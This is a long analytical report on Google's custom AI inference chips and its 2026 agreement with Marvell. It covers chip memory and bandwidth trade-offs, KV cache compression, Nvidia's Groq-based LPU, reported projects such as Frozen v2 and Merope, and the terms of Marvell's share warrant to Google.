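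In that measurement, each token took about 290 microseconds, but at the rack's combined bandwidth of 40 petabytes a second, the LPUs could read all the weights in less than one microsecond. Nearly all of the time must therefore go to other things, presumably passing small results between chips and waiting for earlier steps to finish. Few users can share this speed. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) gives a total of 11,000 tokens a second for a rack running the same model, enough for about three users at the measured rate.

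The gains from pairing LPUs with GPUs are less certain, because they come from Nvidia's own performance curves and projections. In March Nvidia projected up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for a model with two trillion parameters, at 400 tokens a second for each user. But it was comparing the pair with its older GB200 system, so the figure includes whatever the new GPUs contribute on their own. The curves Nvidia presented in August are more informative. ServeTheHome reports that they show up to a fivefold improvement at the highest speed per user, but a fall in total throughput efficiency as more of the work moves to the LPUs. An SRAM chip of this kind suits customers who will pay extra for speed, but it's a poor way to make ordinary inference cheaper.

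Marvell also has relevant experience. Marvell (2020) named Groq as a customer for its custom chip business, and Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and one of the original TPU engineers, said Marvell had helped "make it a reality". In a presentation from the same year, Marvell (2020) described a chip of more than 700 square millimeters that worked the first time and was in volume production. The presentation credits the architecture to Groq and says Marvell took the chip from the final netlist (the finished list of circuits and their connections) to tape-out in under three months. That work is mostly back-end design, so The Decoder overstates Marvell's role when it writes that Marvell "designed" the chip.

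Nvidia got the technology in December 2025, when it licensed Groq's designs and hired Ross and other staff. Press reports put the price at $20 billion. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) repeated that figure when they questioned whether the companies had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* records $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. The accounts may treat the remaining $3 billion separately, for example as pay for the new employees. Groq remains an independent company and calls the license non-exclusive, so the license itself doesn't stop Groq from offering Google the same technology.

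Google might not want an SRAM-heavy chip. Former Google engineers founded Groq in 2016, a year before the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to XPU.pub, a site about processors, a typical language model of the early 2020s had 110 million parameters and fitted comfortably on eight of Groq's LPUs. Ma and Patterson call SRAM-only designs insufficient for current models, and point out that Groq and its rival Cerebras later had to add external memory. If Google did build an SRAM-heavy chip, it would probably leave the KV cache on the TPU, as Nvidia leaves it on the GPU.

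### The case against a separate chip

If two chips share the work of each layer, the example model needs 80 round trips over the link for every token. Dave Lazovsky, Celestial AI's chief executive, told analysts that new systems need a link delay below 200 nanoseconds. At 200 nanoseconds each way, the trips would take 32 microseconds per token, adding about 0.3% to the TPU's 10.6 milliseconds and 11% to the LPX's 290 microseconds. At five microseconds each way, they would take 0.8 milliseconds, which is still minor for the TPU but would make the LPX nearly four times slower. Link delay is therefore a much more serious problem for a chip built for speed than for one built to serve many users cheaply. Light takes about 250 nanoseconds to travel through 50 meters of fiber, so the fiber alone would put memory at the far end of Marvell's optical system over Lazovsky's limit.

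Software may be the bigger difficulty. Unlike a GPU, an LPU follows a schedule that the compiler fixes in advance, down to the clock cycle. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia had to connect the two through an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) and extend its CUDA programming software to the LPU. Google writes its own compiler and models, which would help, but it would still have to choose how many memory chips to install for each TPU. Any fixed ratio would leave one of the two chips underused much of the time, because the KV cache accounts for almost none of the reading when prompts are short and for three quarters of it with ten long conversations.

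Google could also put better memory on the TPU itself. The TPU 8i uses HBM3E. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has the same 288 GB of capacity, but its newer HBM4 delivers 22 TB a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Memory that fast would cut the single long conversation from 10.6 milliseconds per token to 4.2, without a second chip or link. More SRAM would also help, though less than some coverage suggests. In the example, the TPU 8i's 384 MB of SRAM would hold about 2,300 tokens, and the full conversation would need the SRAM of 56 TPUs, although Hart writes that the 384 MB can hold KV caches entirely on the chip.

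Compression takes fewer resources than any of these. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed largely at Google, that stores each number in the KV cache with fewer bits. Simple rounding works badly because a few entries in each cached list are much larger than the rest. The method first rotates each list at random, which spreads its size evenly across the entries and makes them follow a known distribution. It can then round every entry on a scale worked out in advance, without studying the data. Rounding biases the chip's comparisons of queries with keys, so the method stores one more bit per entry to describe the leftover rounding error, which removes the bias. Zandieh and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the rounding step is at most about 2.7 times the theoretical minimum.

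They tested the method on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, averaged 50.06 with both an ordinary 16-bit cache and a 3.5-bit one, and 49.44 with a 2.5-bit one. Quoted savings are usually relative to 16 bits. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) gives the ratio as 16 divided by the number of bits kept, or about 5.3 at three bits. The worked example already assumes eight bits, so 3.5 bits would shrink its cache by a factor of 2.3, from 21.5 GB to 9.4 GB. One TPU 8i could then hold 23 long conversations instead of ten. With ten, the shortest time per token would fall from 33 milliseconds to 19, not counting the extra work of decompressing the cache.

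Google can make that change in software on TPUs it already owns, which removes a good part of the reason for a memory chip. But the tests used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and much larger models may be more or less sensitive to rounding. Hart is wrong to call the method lossless at a sixfold reduction, which means about 2.7 bits, close to the level where Zandieh and colleagues measured a small loss. A follow-up method, *FibQuant* (2026), reaches 34-fold compression, but that result is for GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and the attention outputs only approximately match the originals.

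Compression wouldn't necessarily make a memory chip useless, because the chip could store compressed caches too, and a cache of half the size crosses a link in half the time. Users and agents may also use more context if it becomes cheaper. A deeper risk for Google is that its models change. Ma and Patterson note that diffusion models, which produce all the tokens of an answer together and refine them over several passes, need more computing but no more memory. If Google's models moved toward diffusion before the chip reached its data centers, probably in 2028 or later, Google would have much less use for the chip.

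## Why would Google want another inference TPU?

On 22 April 2026, three days after The Information reported the talks with Marvell, Google announced the TPU 8i, a chip built for inference. No published account lists Marvell among its designers. It seems odd at first that Google was negotiating over another inference chip.

Timing is only part of the answer. In Google's launch post, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat wrote that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google foresaw the demand for inference "several years ago". A chip still under negotiation in April 2026 would probably reach data centers around 2028, when the 8i will be old. But Google could have relied on the 8i's normal successor to replace it, so timing doesn't explain why Google would want an additional design.

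### How the 8i differs from the training chip

The 8i and the TPU 8t, which is designed for training, can each do both training and inference. In November Google added two more systems, the 8i Max and the 8tx, which reuse the same silicon. The figures below for the 8i and 8t come from Gupta and Mugazambi. Those for the 8i Max come from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, which doubled the 8i's numbers because Google hadn't published exact figures.

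| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max | TPU 8tx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Large-scale training | Inference | Inference with very long contexts | Confidential inference, small-scale training |
| Silicon | 8t | 8i | Two 8i chips in one package | 8t |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion | About 20.2 quadrillion | Not stated |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | Not stated | Not stated |
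| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | About 17,200 GB/s | Not stated |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB | 768 MB | Not stated |
| Network layout | 3D torus | Boardfly | Not stated | Boardfly |

The 8i does a fifth less arithmetic than the 8t but has about a third more memory bandwidth. Per unit of arithmetic, it has 64% more bandwidth and nearly four times as much SRAM, which suits decode. According to *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's account of a Google conference talk, the 8t has six stacks of HBM and the 8i has eight. Each stack provides 36 GB and roughly 1,080 GB a second on both chips, so the 8i's extra memory capacity and bandwidth come from its two additional stacks.

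The network differs too. In a 3D torus, each chip connects to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid whose rows loop back on themselves. The farthest chip is halfway around the loop in each dimension, so in a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips a message needs up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. That is fine for training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) quotes Vahdat saying that the old layout "didn't support latency, it supported throughput".

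The delay matters most for mixture-of-experts models. These split each feed-forward part into many blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so any chip may have to send data to any other for every token. Boardfly puts four chips on a board, connects eight boards into a group, and links up to 36 groups through optical switches. That makes 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. No message needs more than seven hops. The 8i also has a circuit beside its network ports that combines partial results from different cores, which avoids a trip through the compute dies.

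Google's claims about cost are less precise. Vahdat writes that the 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood, which would cut the cost of an answer by about 44%. Gupta and Mugazambi say "up to 80%", particularly for large mixture-of-experts models that have to respond quickly, so ordinary work probably gains less. They also claim up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar for training on the 8t, and up to twice its performance per watt for both chips. All these comparisons are with Ironwood, so they don't show how much Google saves by running a model on the 8i instead of the 8t.

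### What the November systems are for

The 8i Max is for long contexts. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Google developed it alongside its work on very large context windows for Gemini, which accepts up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The 70-billion-parameter model from the last section would need about 164 GB of KV cache for a million-token conversation, plus 70 GB for its weights. One 8i could hold a single such conversation and produce at most 37 tokens a second. With twice the bandwidth, the 8i Max could reach about 74.

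It might also hold three of these conversations, depending on its capacity. Dotson reports that Google doubled the HBM, but Google Cloud's official product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists only double the bandwidth. Two 8i chips would have 576 GB of memory combined.

Two separate 8i chips could share the same work, with the same ratio of memory to arithmetic as the 8i Max. The Max lets Google fit twice as much silicon into a rack of the same size, and probably makes the connection between the two chips faster. It makes long conversations more practical but doesn't change the basic economics of decode.

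Google is aiming the 8tx at governments and regulated businesses that want to use advanced models on sensitive data. Companies normally encrypt data when they store or send it, but a chip has to decrypt it to do calculations. The 8tx keeps the decrypted data and the model's weights inside a secure enclave, an area of the hardware isolated from the rest of the machine. It combines the training chip's silicon with AMD host processors instead of the Arm-based Axion processors Google uses with the 8t and 8i.

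Tom's Hardware reported no prices or shipping dates from Google for either system, but Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026) gives their arrival as 2027. Even the 8t and 8i, which Vahdat had promised for general use in 2026, were still labeled "coming soon" on Google's product page after the November announcement.

These additions complicate the case for a Marvell chip. Google says its modular approach delivers specialized systems "in a matter of months rather than years". If it can meet a new need by repackaging a chip or changing the host processor, it has less reason to pay for a new design. But repackaging can't change the balance between memory and arithmetic or remove the HBM.

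### Which company worked on which chip?

Broadcom is usually credited with the 8t, codenamed Sunfish, and MediaTek with the 8i, codenamed Zebrafish. Wccftech's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* reported this split shortly before the launch and noted that Marvell had designed neither chip.

Google hasn't confirmed it. Vahdat's launch post says that Google designed both chips with Google DeepMind, its AI research division, and names no outside design partner. Counterpoint Research puts MediaTek on the 8t instead. Nearly every account agrees with Tom's Hardware that MediaTek joined Broadcom on the eighth generation. Tom's Hardware dates the change to December 2025, but if FUNDA is right that a MediaTek TPU had already failed a tape-out that summer or autumn, December can only be when the news came out.

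The more likely division is therefore Broadcom for the 8t and MediaTek for the 8i, but this isn't established. If it's right, the 8i Max contains MediaTek's work and the 8tx contains Broadcom's, because Google reused the silicon. None of the accounts credits Marvell with any of the four chips.

### Why one inference chip may not be enough

Inference includes jobs that need quite different hardware. Suppose the example model reads the same novel-length prompt of 131,072 tokens. At peak speed, the 8t, Google's training chip, would finish prefill in about 6.5 seconds and the 8i in about 8.1, because prefill depends on arithmetic. The 8i would be faster in decode, at 10.6 milliseconds per token against 14.0. On paper, the 8t would therefore finish the whole job first if the answer were shorter than about 480 tokens, such as a summary of the novel in a few paragraphs.

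Google could run prefill on one kind of chip and decode on another, passing the KV cache between them. This would let it specialize its chips further than it has with the 8t and 8i. A prefill-only chip could work with much less memory bandwidth, and a decode-only chip with much less computing power. No published account describes the TPU in the April report as either kind, but building either would be a sensible reason to design another TPU.

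Inference workloads also conflict in how much speed they need. Google's conference talk showed the cost of inference rising steeply as response time falls, according to ServeTheHome. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that the cost on Ironwood nearly doubles for users who receive 100 tokens a second. Some customers will pay for faster responses. An agent that writes 500 tokens in each of a hundred consecutive steps takes over eight minutes at 100 tokens a second and 50 seconds at 1,000. A company that wants a million documents sorted by morning doesn't need the extra speed. Nvidia's LPU serves the fast end of this range, while the 8i, with its large HBM and modest SRAM, is better suited to the middle.

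The hardware Google needs also depends on the size of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs four 8i chips just to hold them, before any conversations are stored, so a fast network matters a great deal. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up less than 3% of one chip's HBM. Google can fill the rest with users' caches if enough people are using the model, but if it wants very fast answers for a few of them, it pays for memory that mostly sits unused.

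Supply may be the best reason. Each 8i needs a third more HBM stacks than an 8t, and both need advanced packaging, which was already limiting the industry's output. If Google can't get enough HBM or packaging, another HBM chip would only divide the same supply differently. A chip that runs on SRAM or ordinary memory would add to the total number of chips Google could get. It wouldn't avoid every shortage, because SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, and Wccftech also described a bottleneck in TSMC's most advanced manufacturing.

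But every new chip has a fixed cost. As an illustration, if a design and its software cost $500 million and each chip saves Google $1,000, Google has to install half a million chips to break even. Specialized chips are also less flexible. Google can move an 8t from training to inference when demand changes, but a decode chip with little arithmetic capacity would be nearly useless for training. Google's engineers counter that circuits a job doesn't use still take up area and power. At Google's scale, I expect the savings to outweigh the fixed cost for the most common jobs, but not for every niche.

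### A chip built around Gemini

In July 2026, The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* described a more radical idea, a server chip with the blueprint of Gemini built into it. The article cites two people with direct knowledge and gives the chip's informal name as Frozen v2. Google employees working on it projected that it could serve 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPU. The article links the project to a shortage of computing capacity so severe that Google Cloud had turned down outside customers.

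A model's architecture is the number of layers it has, their width, and the order of its operations. An ordinary TPU can run almost any architecture, so it has to schedule each step and choose where to put the results while running. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, Frozen v2 would fix some of those decisions in its transistors, so that it takes fewer steps and moves less data.

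Jeff Dean's original Frozen design also fixed the weights. Taalas, a Toronto startup, has built a chip like that, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 permanently wired in. Taalas claims the chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user without any HBM. Google dropped Dean's version because each chip would have run only one release of Gemini and gone out of date too soon. Frozen v2 can load new weights, so Google could keep using it for later releases with the same architecture.

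That flexibility makes the projected gain harder to explain. Serving six times as many tokens per unit of energy requires cutting the energy per token by 83%, and serving ten times as many requires cutting it by 90%. But a chip with replaceable weights still has to read them from memory. If reading memory takes more than about 17% of a TPU's energy, fixing the architecture in the chip can't produce even a sixfold gain on its own. The engineers were probably counting on a different kind of memory as well.

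The comparison may also overstate the chip's advantage. Google claims its eighth-generation TPUs deliver up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood. If the engineers were comparing Frozen v2 with the 8i, and the next TPU doubles efficiency again before 2028, the lead would shrink to between three and five times, which would still be a very large gain. Vahdat calls power "a binding constraint" in data centers, and a company that can't get more electricity can only serve more users by using less of it on each token.

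The risk is that Gemini's architecture will change. Google has to settle the chip's design perhaps two years before it is in use, and needs Gemini to keep the same architecture for some years after that. Google controls Gemini, so it could keep the architecture, but then it might have to pass up a better one to protect its investment in hardware. A short life for the chip might be tolerable if power is the limit, because on the same power supply a chip six times as efficient as a TPU produces as much in one year as the TPU does in six. Google would still have to buy new chips when the old ones became useless.

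Google seems to take the risk seriously. Tom's Hardware reports that it plans to make fewer of these chips than TPUs, regards this generation partly as a trial, and hasn't decided how much of the model architecture to build into the chip. The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon* reports that Google probably won't offer the chip to outside customers, who want to run their own models. That is a limitation now that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Deployment could begin in 2028 at the earliest, and a Google spokesperson told The Information that not every project reaches production.

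### Where Marvell comes into it

The link between Frozen v2 and Marvell comes from Morgan Stanley, not from the published accounts of The Information's article. *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon, ditching TSMC's CoWoS packaging* (Zafar, 2026) summarized the bank's view on 27 July. Morgan Stanley expected the chip to rely on SRAM and do without CoWoS, with limited production in 2027 and a larger increase in 2028. It named Marvell as a possible partner, but Zafar noted that nobody had confirmed a partner.

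The memory claim is plausible, because SRAM could provide the energy savings that a fixed architecture can't. SRAM would also suit Marvell, which in 2025 announced a custom SRAM design for 2-nanometer chips that it says holds up to 6 gigabits (0.75 GB). If each chip held that much, the example model's weights would fill 94 chips, so an SRAM-only Frozen v2 would need either a small version of Gemini or many chips.

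Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* argues that a low-volume trial chip suits a partner paid for each program better than it suits Broadcom, which is busy with the main TPU line. That is a reasonable case for choosing Marvell, but it doesn't show that Google did so. Futurum, a research firm that has done business with companies in the article, itself lists Marvell's role in Frozen v2 as an open question.

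### Which chip was the "new TPU"?

The four eighth-generation systems are poor candidates for the chip discussed with Marvell. Google had already developed the 8t and 8i by the April talks, and the 8tx and 8i Max reuse their silicon. Icefish, a tenth-generation TPU that may enter production in 2028, fits the timing better, but TweakTown's *Google is in talks with Samsung to build next-gen 'Icefish' TPU* names MediaTek as Google's partner on it.

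Frozen v2, a new inference chip for 2028, fits better. Morgan Stanley linked it to Marvell two days before Google and Marvell signed their agreement. One reason for doubt is that Qianer Liu, who wrote the April report, also co-wrote the July article on Frozen. If Liu had known that the two chips were the same, she would probably have mentioned it in that article, and secondhand accounts of the article don't mention a connection.

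The other serious candidate is a chip codenamed Merope. LaPedus, a chip industry journalist, quotes John Vinh of the investment bank KeyBanc, who believes the Marvell agreement includes this chip and calls it an LPU, like Nvidia's. That matches FUNDA's April description of an answer to Groq and the reported JPMorgan note about a Groq-style chip. The match lends the claim some support, but all three accounts are investment research, and the analysts may have talked to the same people.

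Merope and Frozen v2 could be two names for one project, since both are inference chips expected around 2028, but the volumes make that less likely. Vinh estimated that Merope would bring Marvell $20 billion to $25 billion in 2028 and 2029, far too much for a trial chip made in small numbers. The estimate is also bold, because Marvell's target for custom chips from all its customers was just over $10 billion in fiscal 2029.

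On balance, an LPU-style chip such as Merope best matches the April report, with Frozen v2 second. Neither Google nor Marvell has published the new TPU's name, memory type, manufacturing process or planned volume. The agreement they signed in July covers "AI inference accelerators", which could include either chip or both.

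## Which chips did Google and Marvell agree to build?

Google and Marvell signed their agreement on 29 July 2026. Marvell disclosed it on 19 August in its *Form 8-K* (2026), the form American companies use to report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Futurum noted that neither company put out a press release.

In it, Marvell describes an "expanded partnership" on custom chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem". It lists five kinds: accelerators for AI inference, near-memory compute, and controllers for storage, network interfaces and memory interfaces. The list follows the word "including", so there may be others.

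That one sentence is nearly all the companies have published about the chips. Marvell filed the warrant that gives Google the right to buy Marvell shares, but not the commercial agreement. Much of the coverage was about those shares, and BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026) is a typical example.

The number of shares Google can buy under Marvell's *Warrant to Purchase Common Stock* (2026) depends on Google's purchases of certain chips, so the two companies had to define which chips count. A chip normally counts if the companies have signed a written document for its custom development and Google can decide whether Marvell may sell it to anyone else. An attachment, Exhibit A, lists every chip that counted on the day Marvell issued the warrant. That list might well settle whether the chips from the April report were under contract, but Marvell left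 it out of the public filing. SEC rules allow companies to omit attachments that contain nothing material to investors.

The definition normally excludes off-the-shelf chips, however many Google buys. It covers chips that Marvell has manufactured and sells, which sounds more like Google's turnkey arrangement with Broadcom than the design services FUNDA described in April. Because each chip requires a separate document, the July agreement also appears to be a general framework. If so, the companies could sign it before deciding what every chip would do, which would explain how they went from early talks to a signed agreement in little more than three months.

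### The five kinds of chip

An AI inference accelerator is the closest of the five to a TPU. The term could mean a complete TPU, or a chip like Nvidia's LPU that takes over part of the computation for each answer.

A storage controller runs a flash drive. It assigns each piece of data a location, corrects errors when the drive reads the data back, and spreads writes across the flash cells because they wear out. Flash is much slower than memory but far cheaper, so it suits the KV cache of a conversation that a user left hours ago. A drive with a four-lane PCIe 6.0 connection, which carries about 32 GB a second, could return the 21.5 GB cache from the earlier example in about two thirds of a second at best. Marvell already has a controller for such drives, the Bravera SC6.

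A network interface controller connects a server to the data center's network. It splits outgoing data into packets, sends them, and places incoming data in the server's memory. TPUs that work together on a model have their own direct links, so the controller mainly handles traffic that enters or leaves the group, such as users' prompts and data from storage. Google calls its data center network Jupiter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal* (2026).

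A memory interface controller, such as Marvell's Structera X, sits between a processor and its memory chips and turns each request into the signals those chips need. Near-memory compute, as in Marvell's Structera A, adds processing beside the memory.

Futurum points out that the list matches Marvell's existing memory and storage products "almost item for item", so Google may be ordering customized versions of some of them. "Near-memory compute" could therefore mean only a modified Structera A, although the current chip is far too slow to handle attention for a TPU.

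### How well does this match the April report?

The Information had reported talks about two chips, a new TPU for inference and a memory processing unit. Neither the 8-K nor the warrant mentions that report, and Marvell has not said in any filing that the agreement covers those two chips, so a match can only be inferred by comparing the chips' descriptions.

The new TPU is the closer match, because Marvell's list begins with inference accelerators, but the chip may not be a TPU. Marvell uses "attach" for chips that support a main accelerator, and Futurum includes co-processors in that category. If the inference accelerator is one of these, it would work beside a TPU, much as Nvidia's LPU works beside a GPU. That would fit Merope, the LPU-style chip that KeyBanc's John Vinh believes is in the agreement.

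According to Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026), JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur referred to the whole Google program as "XPU attach custom ASICs" when he questioned Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, on 27 August, and Murphy didn't correct him. This is only weak evidence that the label is accurate, since Sur's question was about revenue and Murphy had no particular reason to argue over categories.

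Others read "TPU ecosystem" more broadly. Futurum puts the inference accelerators in the market for main processors, and SiliconANGLE suggests that Marvell might help with future versions of the TPU 8i. SiliconANGLE's suggestion is a guess, and MediaTek, the more likely partner on the current 8i, would be the more obvious choice for its successor. But the phrase could cover a new TPU as easily as a helper chip.

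The memory processing unit is plausibly the "near-memory compute" on the list. The two terms mean nearly the same thing, and Futurum thinks the listed item closely matches the April description. But nobody has published the chip's design. It could belong with the memory interface controllers if it is mostly a way to attach more memory, or Marvell might well call it an inference accelerator if it is an SRAM chip that helps with decode. It may not be on the list at all if the companies dropped it during the talks.

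The published accounts of The Information's article don't mention storage controllers or network interface controllers. JPMorgan did the most to play down the April story, but it may have had a better idea of how broad the talks were. The short summary of its note mentions a Groq-style chip and networking, both of which fit the list Marvell published four months later.

The Information's sources may not have known about the other chips. Google may also have already awarded some of them to Marvell and so had no need to negotiate them in April.

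### Google was already a customer

Murphy's account supports that second explanation. In his prepared remarks on 27 August, he said the warrant covered "custom programs already in execution" that Marvell had won "over the past several years", along with new design wins and possible future programs. He referred to the customer only as "a key hyperscaler" (a company that runs data centers on a very large scale), but he mentioned the TPU ecosystem, and the analysts called the customer Google.

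Google had already given Marvell custom work before the April report, and the talks were about adding to it, though many readers took the report as news that Google might start working with Marvell. The 8-K's word "expanded" fits this history, as does the opening of the warrant, which refers to commercial arrangements the companies "have entered into and may enter into".

Marvell had told investors a quarter earlier that its custom chip revenue would more than double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Murphy said that forecast already included revenue from the programs in the Google agreement. The memory processing unit would probably not ship in quantity before 2028, so most of the Google revenue in the forecast presumably comes from other chips.

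It is harder to say which chips they agreed to build, because earlier reports of Marvell's work for Google aren't fully consistent. None of the later accounts describes Granite Redux, the chip Google had reportedly planned with Marvell since 2022, as a finished product. The Next Web credited Marvell with work on Axion, while Wallstreetcn wrote that Google had bought only off-the-shelf chips from Marvell.

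Wallstreetcn's account is hard to reconcile with Murphy's. If Marvell had been winning custom designs from Google for several years, the two chips under discussion were not the first. Google could still have bought only standard chips by April, because it may not yet have received any finished custom ones.

Marvell's count of its projects could easily include earlier work for Google. In June 2025, according to Futurum, it had 12 custom devices under way at the four largest US cloud companies, a group that normally includes Google. Nine of the devices were attach chips. Marvell didn't say how many devices each company had ordered, but Converge Digest reported that its attach category already included network interface controllers and memory expanders, which are similar to two of the five groups in the Google agreement.

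Murphy did not give a breakdown when Tom O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, asked how much of the revenue would come from the inference accelerator and how much from the attach chips. He went through the five groups again and said he "wouldn't call out any one of them". When Sur asked about timing, Murphy said some programs were "already in flight", while others were still in execution or just starting production and would contribute much more in fiscal 2029.

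So the five groups can't be sorted into old work, new work and hopes for the future. Google might already be close to receiving a custom memory controller while the near-memory chip is still an idea, or the reverse could be true. Murphy had an incentive to make the agreement sound as large as possible to investors. His statement about existing programs deserves more trust than the one about future programs, because Marvell knows which contracts it has already won.

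### The network chip on Intel's 18A process

One of those existing programs may be a networking chip that Saleem wrote about on 3 June, eight weeks before the agreement. A tipster known as Jukan relayed the story from FUNDA in a post on X. According to the post, Marvell would design the chip for Google, Intel would manufacture it on its 18A process or a variant called 18AP, and mass production would begin by the end of 2027. The chip would accompany a future TPU codenamed Humufish, which Google is working on with MediaTek.

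FUNDA reported Google's negotiations with Marvell before The Information did, and Marvell's August list includes network interface controllers, which makes FUNDA's general claim more believable. But the filing doesn't mention Intel, Humufish or a production date.

The descriptions don't quite match, either. Saleem says the chip links accelerators to each other, whereas a network interface controller connects a server to the wider data center network. Saleem may just be explaining network chips in general, since the post itself gives no such detail. If the explanation is accurate, though, the chip is of a kind that Marvell didn't list.

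Google could plausibly choose Intel. Saleem cites the shortage of TSMC's most advanced capacity and reports that Intel will also package Humufish. Using Intel would be harder for Marvell, because a network chip depends heavily on SerDes circuits, which engineers have to adapt to each manufacturing process. Futurum lists a 2-nanometer design platform at TSMC among Marvell's strengths and mentions nothing comparable at Intel. Marvell may have adapted its circuits to Intel's process without publicizing it, but if not, the schedule looks tight.

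The schedule looks tight in any case. A chip in mass production by the end of 2027 would probably need to reach tape-out by early that year, to leave time for testing, possible corrections and wafer orders. If the post is right about the date, Marvell must have been well into the design by June 2026, even though the post says Marvell "will design" the chip. FUNDA couldn't say which version of the process Intel would use, so either Google hadn't decided or FUNDA's source didn't know. Marvell is likely to make a network chip for Google, but a single newsletter is still the only source for Intel's role and the 2027 date.

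### What is Kestrel?

The warrant names one custom product, Kestrel, in a clause about when Google may sell a small part of its shares. Google earns about 1.36 million of the nearly 59 million shares just by waiting, over the first year, and it can't sell these until 10 November 2027. This lock-up ends early if Google finishes qualifying the final production version of Kestrel before then. Qualification is the testing a customer does to make sure a chip works reliably in its own systems before accepting it in volume.

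(The warrant describes 10 November as 15 months after the issue date. Fifteen months from 18 August 2026 is actually 18 November 2027, so the date may be left over from a draft that expected an earlier signing.)

The clause would be pointless if the companies thought Kestrel had no chance of qualifying before November 2027. To make that date, Marvell would need final production chips ready for testing by roughly the middle of 2027, so Kestrel's design was probably well advanced when the companies signed. Kestrel is therefore unlikely to be the memory processing unit, since Google and Marvell hoped to finish designing that chip in 2027 at the earliest and still had test production ahead of them. It could be that chip if they finished the design in January and everything went well, but it is more likely to be one of the programs already in execution.

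FUNDA's network chip fits the dates very well, since Google would qualify it in the autumn of 2027 and mass production would start by the end of the year. The dates would also suit a custom storage or memory controller, or an inference accelerator that had been in development for longer than the April report implied. In the warrant, the companies call Kestrel only a "custom product" and don't indicate its function, its manufacturer or the TPU it might work with.

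The codename Kestrel is slightly more informative. Google has lately named its TPUs after fish, including Sunfish, Zebrafish, Humufish and Icefish, and a kestrel is a small falcon, so the chip may not be a TPU. But Marvell could have chosen the name, and Merope, which is a star, doesn't fit the fish pattern either.

Kestrel's place in the warrant also doesn't show that it is the most important chip in the agreement. The companies may have picked it only because they expected it to be finished next. The lock-up covers only 2.3% of the shares. At Marvell's closing price of $237 on the day of the disclosure, Google's gain on those shares would have been about $41 million, far too little to affect how quickly Google qualifies a chip. The restriction also ends in November 2027 whether or not Kestrel is ready, so the date isn't a deadline for the chip.

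## How does the share warrant work, and does it commit Google to buy?

Marvell's warrant gives Google the right to buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each until 18 August 2033. Google can profit when the market price is above $206.58, and it can let the warrant expire if the price never rises that high. But Google must first earn the right to buy the shares, and it does so for nearly all of them by buying custom chips.

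Google earns the right to buy the shares in stages, a process called vesting. Of the total, 1,360,867 shares depend only on time and vest in four nearly equal parts over the first year. The first 340,216 vested on 18 November 2026. The other 57,610,040 vest in 240 steps, one for each $500 million of qualifying revenue Marvell takes in from Google. Each step covers 240,042 shares, except the last, which covers 40 fewer. Purchases of $10 billion would therefore vest 20 steps, or about 4.8 million shares, which would cost Google about $992 million to buy.

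The count of Google's purchases began on 1 August 2026 and ends on 29 January 2033. Purchases add up across years, so Google loses no progress in a slow year. If it buys $300 million of chips one year and $200 million the next, it earns the first step.

### Which purchases count

A chip normally counts toward vesting only if it is custom and Google controls sales of the whole chip to others. If Marvell put a compression circuit made for Google into a memory controller that it also sold to Microsoft, the controller wouldn't qualify, even if Google had exclusive rights to the circuit. The companies can agree in writing to count a product that fails this test, so Marvell could offer to include an off-the-shelf chip as a concession.

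The rule makes sense for Marvell because a chip that only Google may buy is risky to develop. If Google changes its mind, Marvell can't sell the leftover stock to another customer.

Revenue counts whether Google buys the chips directly or a server manufacturer buys them on Google's behalf. Orders don't count until Marvell records them as revenue, which normally happens around delivery, and refunds and returns reduce the total. If Google ordered $2 billion of chips in 2032 for delivery in 2034, none of that order would count. The fees Google pays Marvell for engineering work probably don't count either, since the definition covers revenue from purchases of the products.

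Within 30 days of the end of each fiscal quarter, Marvell has to tell Google how much revenue qualified. If any shares vested, Google then has 20 business days to object to the calculation, and the companies have another 30 to settle the dispute. After that, Google can take it to an independent accounting firm of its choice, which Marvell can't unreasonably refuse. The firm decides only the amount of revenue, and its figure is final unless it contains an obvious arithmetic mistake. Google pays the firm's bill unless the firm finds a step that Marvell failed to report.

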